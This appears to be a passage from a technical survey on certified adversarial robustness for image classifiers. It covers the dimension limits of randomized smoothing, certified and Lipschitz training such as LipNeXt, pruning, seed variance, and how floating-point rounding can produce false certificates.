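Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider symmetric noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each value. Their argument needs only one bad classifier. Put the input at zero, and let the classifier add up all $d$ values and answer A if the total is at most $s$. The noise in the total has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt d$, because independent errors partly cancel. If A gets a share $p$ of the votes, Chebyshev's inequality for a symmetric distribution gives

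$$1-p\le\frac{d\sigma^2}{2s^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{2(1-p)}}.$$

An attacker who adds $\epsilon$ to every value moves the total by $\epsilon d$, with no cancellation, and A loses its majority once $\epsilon d$ exceeds $s$. No certificate based on $p$ alone can therefore exceed

$$r_\infty\le\frac{s}{d}\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d(1-p)}}.$$

For $p=0.99$, this limit is $7.1\sigma/\sqrt d$. Gaussian noise already achieves $2.3\sigma/\sqrt d$, so the best independent noise could improve on it by at most a factor of about three. For a general ℓp norm with $p>2$, the same argument gives a limit proportional to $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$.

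Some noise distributions give a much smaller radius. If the noise on each of the $d$ input values is uniform between −1 and 1, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below $2/d$ regardless of the votes. For a 224-by-224 color image, that limit is about 0.003/255.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence. For a certificate to work for every base classifier, the noise must look almost the same after the attacker shifts it, since otherwise some classifier could detect the shift. An ℓ∞ ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains shifts of Euclidean length about $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in at least $d/2$ perpendicular directions, and the noise has to be wide in all of them. Its variance must therefore grow in proportion to $d$ for at least 99% of the input values. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying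 an ℓ2 radius and dividing by $\sqrt d$ is almost optimal.

"Almost" allows for a large constant. The table shows what the bounds give for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a 224-by-224 image, in a two-class problem where the leading class gets 75% of the votes.

| Noise | Standard deviation per value |
|---|---|
| Any distribution | At least 0.61 |
| Independent for each value | At least 8.6 |
| Gaussian | 18 |

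The theory does not exclude a distribution that needs far less noise than a Gaussian at this image size, but Kumar and colleagues found no sign that the shape of the noise distribution helps in practice. On CIFAR-10, the share of votes for the correct class depended on the standard deviation of the noise and hardly at all on the shape of its distribution.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove the broadest limit, which holds even if the noise distribution changes from input to input. They assume that for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some classifier can still tell them apart after smoothing. Under this assumption, a method that uses only vote shares can certify an ℓ∞ radius of order at most $1/\sqrt d$ when those shares are not too far above one half. In the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms the limit is a constant, so a larger input need not reduce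 the radius.

Their ℓ1 experiments fit this. With uniform noise, they certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images and 42% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 2, although the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values. The earlier method, which used Laplace noise, had certified 16% and 26%, respectively.

The theorem does not cover methods that use more information about the base classifier than its vote share. Yang and colleagues mention one such method, but it is about 100 times slower.

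### When higher resolution compensates

These results describe how much noise an ℓ∞ certificate needs. Cohen and colleagues argue that a high-resolution image can tolerate more noise, because neighboring pixels carry much of the same information and averaging them removes noise.

Suppose a smoothed classifier works on 56-by-56 images with σ = 0.5. To classify a 224-by-224 image, put a step in front of the base classifier that averages each 4-by-4 block of pixels. The average of 16 independent noise values has a quarter of their standard deviation, so noise of σ = 2 on the large image becomes noise of σ = 0.5 on the small one. The base classifier gets exactly the same distribution of noisy images as before, and the votes don't change. If 90% of them go to the leading class, then

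| | 56 by 56 | 224 by 224 with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 2 |
| ℓ2 radius | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| $\sqrt d$ | 97 | 388 |
| ℓ∞ radius | 1.7/255 | 1.7/255 |

The ℓ2 radius is four times as large and the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged. The amount of computation hardly changes either, since the network still runs on a 56-by-56 image. The program must not clip the noisy values to [0, 1] before averaging, because clipping changes how the noise averages out.

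This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because averaging breaks its assumption. Two images that differ in a single color value can be at ℓ∞ distance 1, and noise that grows with $\sqrt d$ hides such a difference. Yang and colleagues call their assumption very mild, but few photograph classifiers need to detect one changed pixel. A system for reading small print or finding tiny lesions may need detail almost that fine, which averaging would remove.

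Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10 images at widths of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. With σ = 0.12, the networks handled noise so much better at higher resolution that the certified radius grew even in norms where the formula alone predicts a decline. But between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the median ℓ2 radius hardly increased, so the ℓ∞ radius fell by nearly the full factor of seven.

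Cohen and colleagues' results show the same problem. For each radius, the table gives the highest certified accuracy at any of their noise levels.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | As an ℓ∞ radius | ImageNet | As an ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 2.3/255 | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 22% | 4.6/255 | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 6.9/255 | 29% | 0.99/255 |
| 2.5 | – | – | 15% | 1.6/255 |
| 3.0 | – | – | 12% | 2.0/255 |

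Perfect averaging would make the ℓ2 radius seven times as large at the same accuracy, but at an accuracy of about 15%, it grew only from 1.5 to 2.5. The comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution, because ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of 10, and many of them differ only in detail.

An operator can find out which case applies by shrinking the test images and measuring ordinary accuracy. If accuracy barely falls at half the width, a base classifier that first averages its input down to that size allows twice the noise and twice the ℓ2 radius, with about a quarter of the computation per pass.

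### Projecting or splitting the input

Averaging keeps a fixed set of coarse features. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, choose the features from the data instead. They compute the principal components of the training images, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, and keep the first few hundred. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the classifier reduces an image $x$ to $U^{\mathsf T}x$, adds noise there, reconstructs an image and classifies it. A certified radius $R$ in the reduced space covers every change δ to the original image with

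$$\|U^{\mathsf T}\delta\|_2\le R.$$

The guarantee holds for changes of any size along the discarded directions, because the projection removes them. This removes a weakness of ordinary networks. When attacks on those networks were restricted to such directions but could change each value by roughly four times as much as standard attacks, they succeeded about as often.

Pfrommer and colleagues measure the gain by the volume of the certified region inside the cube of valid images:

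| | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, projected | Median volume, standard | Median volume, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 450 components | 87.8% | 85.8% | $10^{-4377}$ | $10^{-3175}$ |
| SVHN (house numbers), 150 components | 92.6% | 91.4% | $10^{-4280}$ | $10^{-1578}$ |

A gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude in volume over 3,072 dimensions is the same as stretching a region by a factor of 2.5 in every dimension. For SVHN the factor is 7.6.

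The certified ℓ2 radii in the reduced space were similar to those of standard smoothing, so the projection does not improve the ℓ2 radius. It probably improves the ℓ∞ radius little too. The worst case for the ℓ∞ radius is a change of the same size to every value, such as a uniform change in brightness. The projection preserves this change because overall brightness is close to the first principal component of most photograph collections.

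Computing the volume bound took 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and for ImageNet the calculation did not fit in memory. But an auditor can use one matrix product to check whether a particular change is covered, without computing the volume.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide the pixels of each 2-by-2 block between two smaller images. They smooth a separate classifier on each one and add up the vote shares. If the leading class gets shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the certified radius for the whole image is

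$$R=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)+\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

An attacker can change the answer only if the lengths of the changes to the two halves add up to at least $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)+\Phi^{-1}(p_2))$. By Pythagoras, the overall change is shortest when the two lengths are equal, which gives the factor $1/\sqrt2$. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes in each half, the radius is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for standard smoothing with the same vote share.

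The same vote share is hard to keep, though, because each classifier has half the pixels and can average out less noise. If the evidence is spread evenly over the pixels and the classifier uses all of it, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ falls by a factor of √2 and the gain disappears. Splitting helps when the original network fails to use its redundant pixels. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that real networks do fail in this way.

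Their explanation of the gain is less convincing. They cite a 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues and say that smoothing's ℓ2 radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. The bound multiplies $5/\sqrt d$ by the radius of a ball that contains slightly more than a share $p$ of the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the product stays near 5σ at every input size. Their plot declines because they set σ to $1/\sqrt d$. With two equal halves, their own limit is about √2 times as high and depends on $d$ in the same way.

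### Splitting the input region in a verifier

For verifiers, the number of inputs that can vary matters more than the size of the image. A verifier that splits inputs cuts the region into smaller boxes and bounds the score in each. In the three-neuron network, interval propagation gives a lower limit of −1 for the square in which both inputs range from −1 to 1. In a box of side $w$ whose lowest value of $x_1$ is $a$, intervals give $h_1+h_2\ge2a-w$. If $x_1$ can be positive in the box, $2h_3$ is at most $2a+2w$, so

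$$s\ge1+(2a-w)-(2a+2w)=1-3w.$$

If $x_1$ cannot be positive, $h_3$ is zero and $s$ is at least 1. Dividing each input into seven slices gives $w=2/7$ and makes the limit positive, so even the crudest method available can certify the answer with 49 boxes.

Splitting each of five inputs into seven slices produces 16,807 boxes, which an accelerator can process in a few batches. A full image has far too many inputs for this, and splitting only some of them does not help much. If all inputs contribute equally to the looseness of the bounds, halving the range of one removes 10% of the looseness when there are five inputs, but only 0.0003% when there are 150,528.

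The same image network becomes much easier to verify if only a few quantities vary. Suppose the property is that the answer survives any uniform brightness change of up to 8/255. The inputs then lie on a line segment $x+tv$, where every entry of $v$ is 1, and the first layer computes

$$W(x+tv)+b=(Wx+b)+t\,(Wv).$$

This is a layer with a single input, $t$. A verifier can cut the range of $t$ into 1,000 slices, and few neurons are likely to be unstable in each. Memory use can also fall. With four varying quantities, a verifier that carries linear bounds forward from the input needs a coefficient matrix of about 13 MB for ResNet-50's first feature map, instead of 483 GB. Deep networks can still be hard to verify in the worst case, even with one input. The certificate also covers far less, since it excludes changes that affect pixels independently.

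Rotation, scaling and shifting also have few parameters, but pixel values depend on them nonlinearly. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) search such parameter ranges along a space-filling curve, a single line that passes through every part of the region. They applied the method to ImageNet networks as large as ResNet-152, to vision transformers and to video classifiers. The number of test points still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because halving the spacing between points in $k$ dimensions takes $2^k$ times as many.

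Their lower limit on the score also depends on an estimate of how fast the score can change along the curve. If the estimate is too low, the method can classify a fragile input as robust. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which this cannot happen, and found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks even when those conditions were not met. An auditor who needs a certificate has to check that the conditions hold, because without them the method tests robustness very thoroughly but does not prove it.

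## Training networks that are cheap to certify

The methods so far certify networks that have already been trained, and much of the computation they need comes from unstable neurons and loose bounds that different training could have avoided. Someone who controls the training can produce a network that can be certified with little computation. This training takes longer and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

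### Training on interval bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, which is small when the network's output is correct by a wide margin. For a network with a single score $s$, a standard loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. Certified training aims to lower the loss at the point within the radius where it is highest. Finding that point exactly is as hard as verification, so every method uses an estimate.

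The two-neuron network from the first section, at the input (3, 1) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, shows the options:

| Where the score comes from | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 2 | 0.13 |
| The worst point in the region | 1 | 0.31 |
| The lower limit from interval propagation | −1 | 1.31 |

Adversarial training attacks the network at every step and uses the loss at the point the attack finds, here at most 0.31. Interval training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, here 1.31. Lowering this bound makes the network more robust, tightens its intervals, or both. Once the bound falls below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the lower limit is positive, which certifies the answer.

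Interval training also leaves few unstable neurons. In the first layer, a neuron's input ranges over $c\pm r\sum_i|w_i|$, where $c$ is its value at the original input and the $w_i$ are its weights. Training can keep zero out of this range by shrinking the weights or moving $c$ away from zero. Moving $c$ below zero helps most, because a neuron that is always off outputs 0 and adds no width to the ranges in the next layer.

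In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main training methods under equal conditions on a 7-layer convolutional network. With interval training on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, between 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons were unstable. The lower bound comes from sampling inputs and the upper bound from interval propagation.

If an ordinary training step takes time $T$, a step with interval bounds takes $2T$ because it computes both lower and upper limits. Using tighter CROWN bounds on the output raises this to $4T$. Training with these tighter bounds often produces worse networks, which researchers attribute to a less smooth loss.

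### Cheap to train or cheap to verify

The most accurate recent methods use intervals sparingly. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

$$(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\tau\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

with τ = 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and τ = 0.5 at 8/255. With $M$ attack steps, each training step takes $(M+2)T$. This mixture is no longer an upper limit on the worst-case loss, but the guarantee is unaffected, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

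The verifier then has more to do. These are Mao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with TAPS as another method that mixes attacks and intervals:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified by intervals alone | Certified with branch and bound | Training time | Verification per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 3 hours | 13 seconds |
| TAPS | 74.4% | 28.2% | 61.3% | 31 hours | 11 seconds |
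| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 64.4% | 10 hours | 27 seconds |

The third column matters for a service that must certify each query as it arrives. A network trained purely with interval bounds certifies 54.2% of images using about as much computation as two forward passes. Branch and bound adds only 1.8 points and takes up nearly all of the 13 seconds. MTL-IBP certifies 8 points more than interval training in an audit, but almost nothing on a tight deadline.

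Adversarial training alone does not make a network verifiable in practice. Mao and colleagues tested networks trained this way on ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and the verifier certified none of them.

### The accuracy given up

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) recovers some of the lost accuracy by distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student learns to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher of the same design, while a mixed loss keeps the student verifiable. Each pair in the table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. "Undefended" is the accuracy of the same 7-layer design after ordinary training.

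| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Undefended | Intervals only | MTL-IBP | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 81.6% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 26.8% / 19.8% | 36.0% / 27.7% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | – | – | – | 28.6% / 14.1% |

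The best method loses about 10 points of ordinary accuracy at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius and 36 at the larger one. For downscaled ImageNet, the nearest available comparison is the adversarially trained teacher, which reached 40.3%. An undefended network would probably be somewhat more accurate, as it is on the other two datasets.

Certifying the downscaled ImageNet model was still slow. Training took about 4 days on one GPU and verification about 12 days, or 21 seconds for each of the 50,000 images.

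To compare students with their teachers, De Palma also certified only the first 500 images of each test set. On downscaled ImageNet, the student's certified accuracy was 5.6% on those images, against 14.1% on the full set. A random sample of 500 would typically differ from the full set by about 1.6 points, so the first 500 are probably not representative. An auditor who certifies a subset should draw it at random.

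Like many earlier researchers, De Palma tuned the training settings on the evaluation images, so certified accuracy on new images may be slightly lower. The certificates for individual images remain valid.

Training networks to be easy to certify gives better ℓ∞ guarantees than smoothing, as smoothing's dependence on $\sqrt d$ would suggest. Mao and colleagues list a recent smoothing method that certified at most 52.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.4% for MTL-IBP.

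### The radius of a Lipschitz network

For ℓ2 guarantees, a designer can build the certificate into the network. Let $f(x)$ be the list of class scores. The network is 1-Lipschitz if the scores never change by more than the input does:

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\le\|x'-x\|_2.$$

Suppose class A leads the runner-up B by a margin $m$, and an attacker changes the scores by $\Delta$. The margin changes by $\Delta_A-\Delta_B$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

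$$|\Delta_A-\Delta_B|\le\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2\le\sqrt2\,\|x'-x\|_2.$$

The answer therefore cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt2}.$$

If a network's scores can change no faster than its input and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the certified radius is 0.42. The forward pass that produces the answer also produces both scores, so the certificate adds only a subtraction and a division. If the scores can change up to $K$ times as fast as the input, the radius is $m/(\sqrt2K)$, where $m$ is the difference between the top two scores. The operator computes $K$ once, before any queries arrive.

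The difficulty is finding a small $K$. The usual bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. In the two-neuron network, the weight matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with spectral norm 3. The score $h_1-h_2$ adds a factor of √2, so the certified radius at (3, 1) is $2/(3\sqrt2)=0.47$. The true radius is 1.41. The matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) threefold, but the score depends only on the direction (1, −1), which it doesn't stretch at all. Across ten layers, a factor of 3 in each would make the radius 59,000 times too small.

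An orthogonal matrix avoids this loss because it preserves the length of every vector. Lipschitz networks therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers.

The difficulty of keeping layers orthogonal limited the size of these networks. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to the weights, which breaks orthogonality. Most earlier designs therefore stored an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at every step, using a matrix inverse, a matrix square root or a long series. For convolutions, some also moved the computation into the frequency domain, which requires complex numbers and prevents full use of low-precision hardware. According to *LipNeXt*, most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters.

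### How LipNeXt reaches two billion parameters

*LipNeXt*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, changes both the training step and the layers. Instead of adding a correction to an orthogonal matrix $X$, it multiplies $X$ by a small rotation:

$$X\leftarrow X\exp(A),\qquad A^{\mathsf T}=-A.$$

The exponential of such an $A$ is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which a few terms of the series are enough:

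$$\exp(A)\approx I+A+\tfrac12A^2.$$

For a rotation by 0.01 radians in two dimensions, this approximation changes a vector's length by about one part in 800 million. A million such steps would change it by about 0.1%. *LipNeXt* uses more terms for larger steps and replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (a pass through the training data). The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

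The network also has to combine information from neighboring parts of an image, and convolutions normally do this. *LipNeXt* proves that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Averaging neighboring pixels doesn't preserve all lengths, because it turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros.

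The network therefore shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. The shifts need no weights or arithmetic. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with these shifts, 62.2% with no shifts, and 79.0% when every channel was shifted. The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

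The ImageNet results below give ordinary, then certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* trains a separate model for each ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch, 8 H100s | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
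| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The 8-point gain at radius 1 is over LiResNet, which is about 40 times smaller and is the only earlier network compared at that radius. At radius 36/255, the gain over BRONet is 3.6 points, or 0.5 points if BRONet is also trained on generated images. Training the largest model takes about 240 GPU-hours per 100 epochs.

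In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening the layers to give the network 16 times as many parameters increased certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

### Can certification reach large models?

A network with 2 billion parameters can certify its own answers in one pass, so size alone no longer rules out certification. Large models are still difficult to verify with bound propagation and branch and bound. The standard test case for these methods remains the 7-layer convolutional network, both in De Palma's work and in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

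Accuracy is a larger problem. *LipNeXt* compares its method with smoothing on false certificates and running time, but smoothing certifies far more images at the same radius. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images in 2019, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, and those certificates also hold at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. The smoothing figures come from smaller samples of images, but sampling error cannot explain gaps of 15 and 30 points.

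Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1. If each further doubling added as much, matching 37% would take about 11 doublings, or 2,000 times as many parameters. Larger training sets may work better. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images and doubling the size of the network raised ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 81.7%.

One pass through a network this large also takes much longer than one pass through ResNet-50. LipNeXt applies its matrices at every position of a grid. If the grid is 16 by 16, a pass takes about 550 billion multiplications, as many as 130 passes through ResNet-50. Smoothing needs about that many passes for a prediction, but thousands for a certificate.

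These results also cover only image classification and input changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. Language models rely on attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound, so the design does not carry over to them directly.

### Pruning before verification

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons from a trained network, which is then usually trained further to recover accuracy. It can make verification easier for the same reason that interval training does. Removing a weight narrows the range of the neuron it fed, and removing a neuron leaves one fewer that might be unstable. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) tested several pruning methods and verifiers in *Verification of Neural Networks* and found that pruning helped verification for some combinations of the two.

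The certificate covers the pruned network, so the operator should normally deploy that one. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a way to transfer the guarantee to the original. If each score differs by at most τ between the two networks everywhere in the region, each margin differs by at most 2τ. For example, if the pruned network has a verified margin of 0.5 and τ is 0.2, the original has a margin of at least 0.1. But τ has to hold at every point in the region, so finding it is itself a verification problem, and comparing the networks on sampled inputs is not enough.

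Testing whether pruning helps requires training several networks with and without it, because certified robustness can vary greatly between random seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a standard deviation of 28.9 points in certified robustness across ten small MNIST networks, checked with α,β-CROWN at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. With that much variation in robustness, even a comparison of ten pruned and ten unpruned networks could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. On images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness was at most 11.8 points.

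According to the same study, this variation casts doubt on the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt's 8 points. That goes too far, because the ten networks were trained in the ordinary way rather than for certification. When Mao and colleagues repeated certified training with three seeds per method, the standard deviation of certified accuracy never exceeded 0.7 points. Certified training seems to remove most of the variation, but papers should still report how much remains, which *LipNeXt* does not.

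### When rounding breaks the certificate

The Lipschitz radius assumes exact arithmetic. A network that rounds is not Lipschitz, because two almost identical inputs can round to outputs a fixed distance apart. The bounds on $K$ are usually loose, so they might leave enough room for rounding errors.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that they do not always. The test used a certifier with a computer-checked proof of correctness for exact arithmetic. Murray searched close to the decision boundaries of three image classifiers and found false certificates in every number format:

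| Format | Significant bits | ℓ2 radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | About 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| float32 | 24 | About 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| float64 | 53 | About $10^{-16}$ to $5\times10^{-15}$ |

At the usual radii for these classifiers, 0.14 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates in float32. Rounding is therefore a minor risk for networks trained in good faith and run in float32.

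Rounding error is a serious risk if the network's supplier is untrustworthy. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. In float32, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the fine detail. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. With similar changes to the CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

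A sound implementation needs three things that the simple margin check lacks.

1. **An upper bound on every spectral norm.** Power iteration, a common method, approaches the norm from below and can overstate the radius. Gram iteration approaches it from above. For the matrix $W$ above, the square root of the sum of squared entries gives 3.16. Applying the same formula to $W^{\mathsf T}W$ and taking a square root gives 3.009, and one more round gives 3.00006. The program also has to add its own rounding errors to the bound.
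2. **A check for overflow.** No intermediate value may exceed the largest number the format can hold, for any input within the radius.
3. **An allowance for rounding in the network.** If $\hat m$ is the computed margin and $L$ bounds how fast the exact margin can change, the test at radius $r$ becomes

$$\hat m-L\,r-E_{\text{input}}-E_{\text{ball}}>0.$$

Both error terms are needed because rounding may have raised the margin at the original input and may lower it at the attacked input.

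Murray's certifier does all this in 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-time calculation of seconds to minutes. It rejected every false certificate found earlier. These are the shares of inputs it certified in float32:

| Model and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
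| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The last column uses an extra run of the network in float64 to measure how large the values inside it are, which tightens the error terms. CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding errors grow with the length of the whole input, while the allowance for an attack grows only with the radius. The input's length is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for a handwriting model of the same design, which lost only 1.2 points.

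Most verifiers that use bound propagation, including α,β-CROWN, also assume exact arithmetic. Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN, which accounts for rounding. ERAN's float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five models.

Neither tool certified any input in float16. The error in a sum of $n$ products grows roughly with $nu$, where $u$ is the format's relative rounding error, and the bounds become useless once $nu$ approaches 1. For the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, $nu$ is 1.5 in float16 and 0.0002 in float32. Float16 networks may still be robust at ordinary radii, but these methods cannot prove it. Accelerators that multiply in float16 but add in float32 accumulate much less rounding error, and Murray leaves an analysis of them to future work.

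LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a format with only 8 significant bits. The 2-billion-parameter model has layers of width 5,792, so $nu$ would be about 23 if the trained network also did all its arithmetic in bfloat16, and 0.0003 if it used float32. An operator who wants a defensible certificate should therefore convert the trained weights to float32, bound their norms again and run the network in that format. The weights would then take about 8 GB instead of 4. Murray's program handles only dense ReLU networks so far. Its theory already allows absolute-value activations, and shifting channels causes no rounding, but LipNeXt's pooling step would need its own error term.
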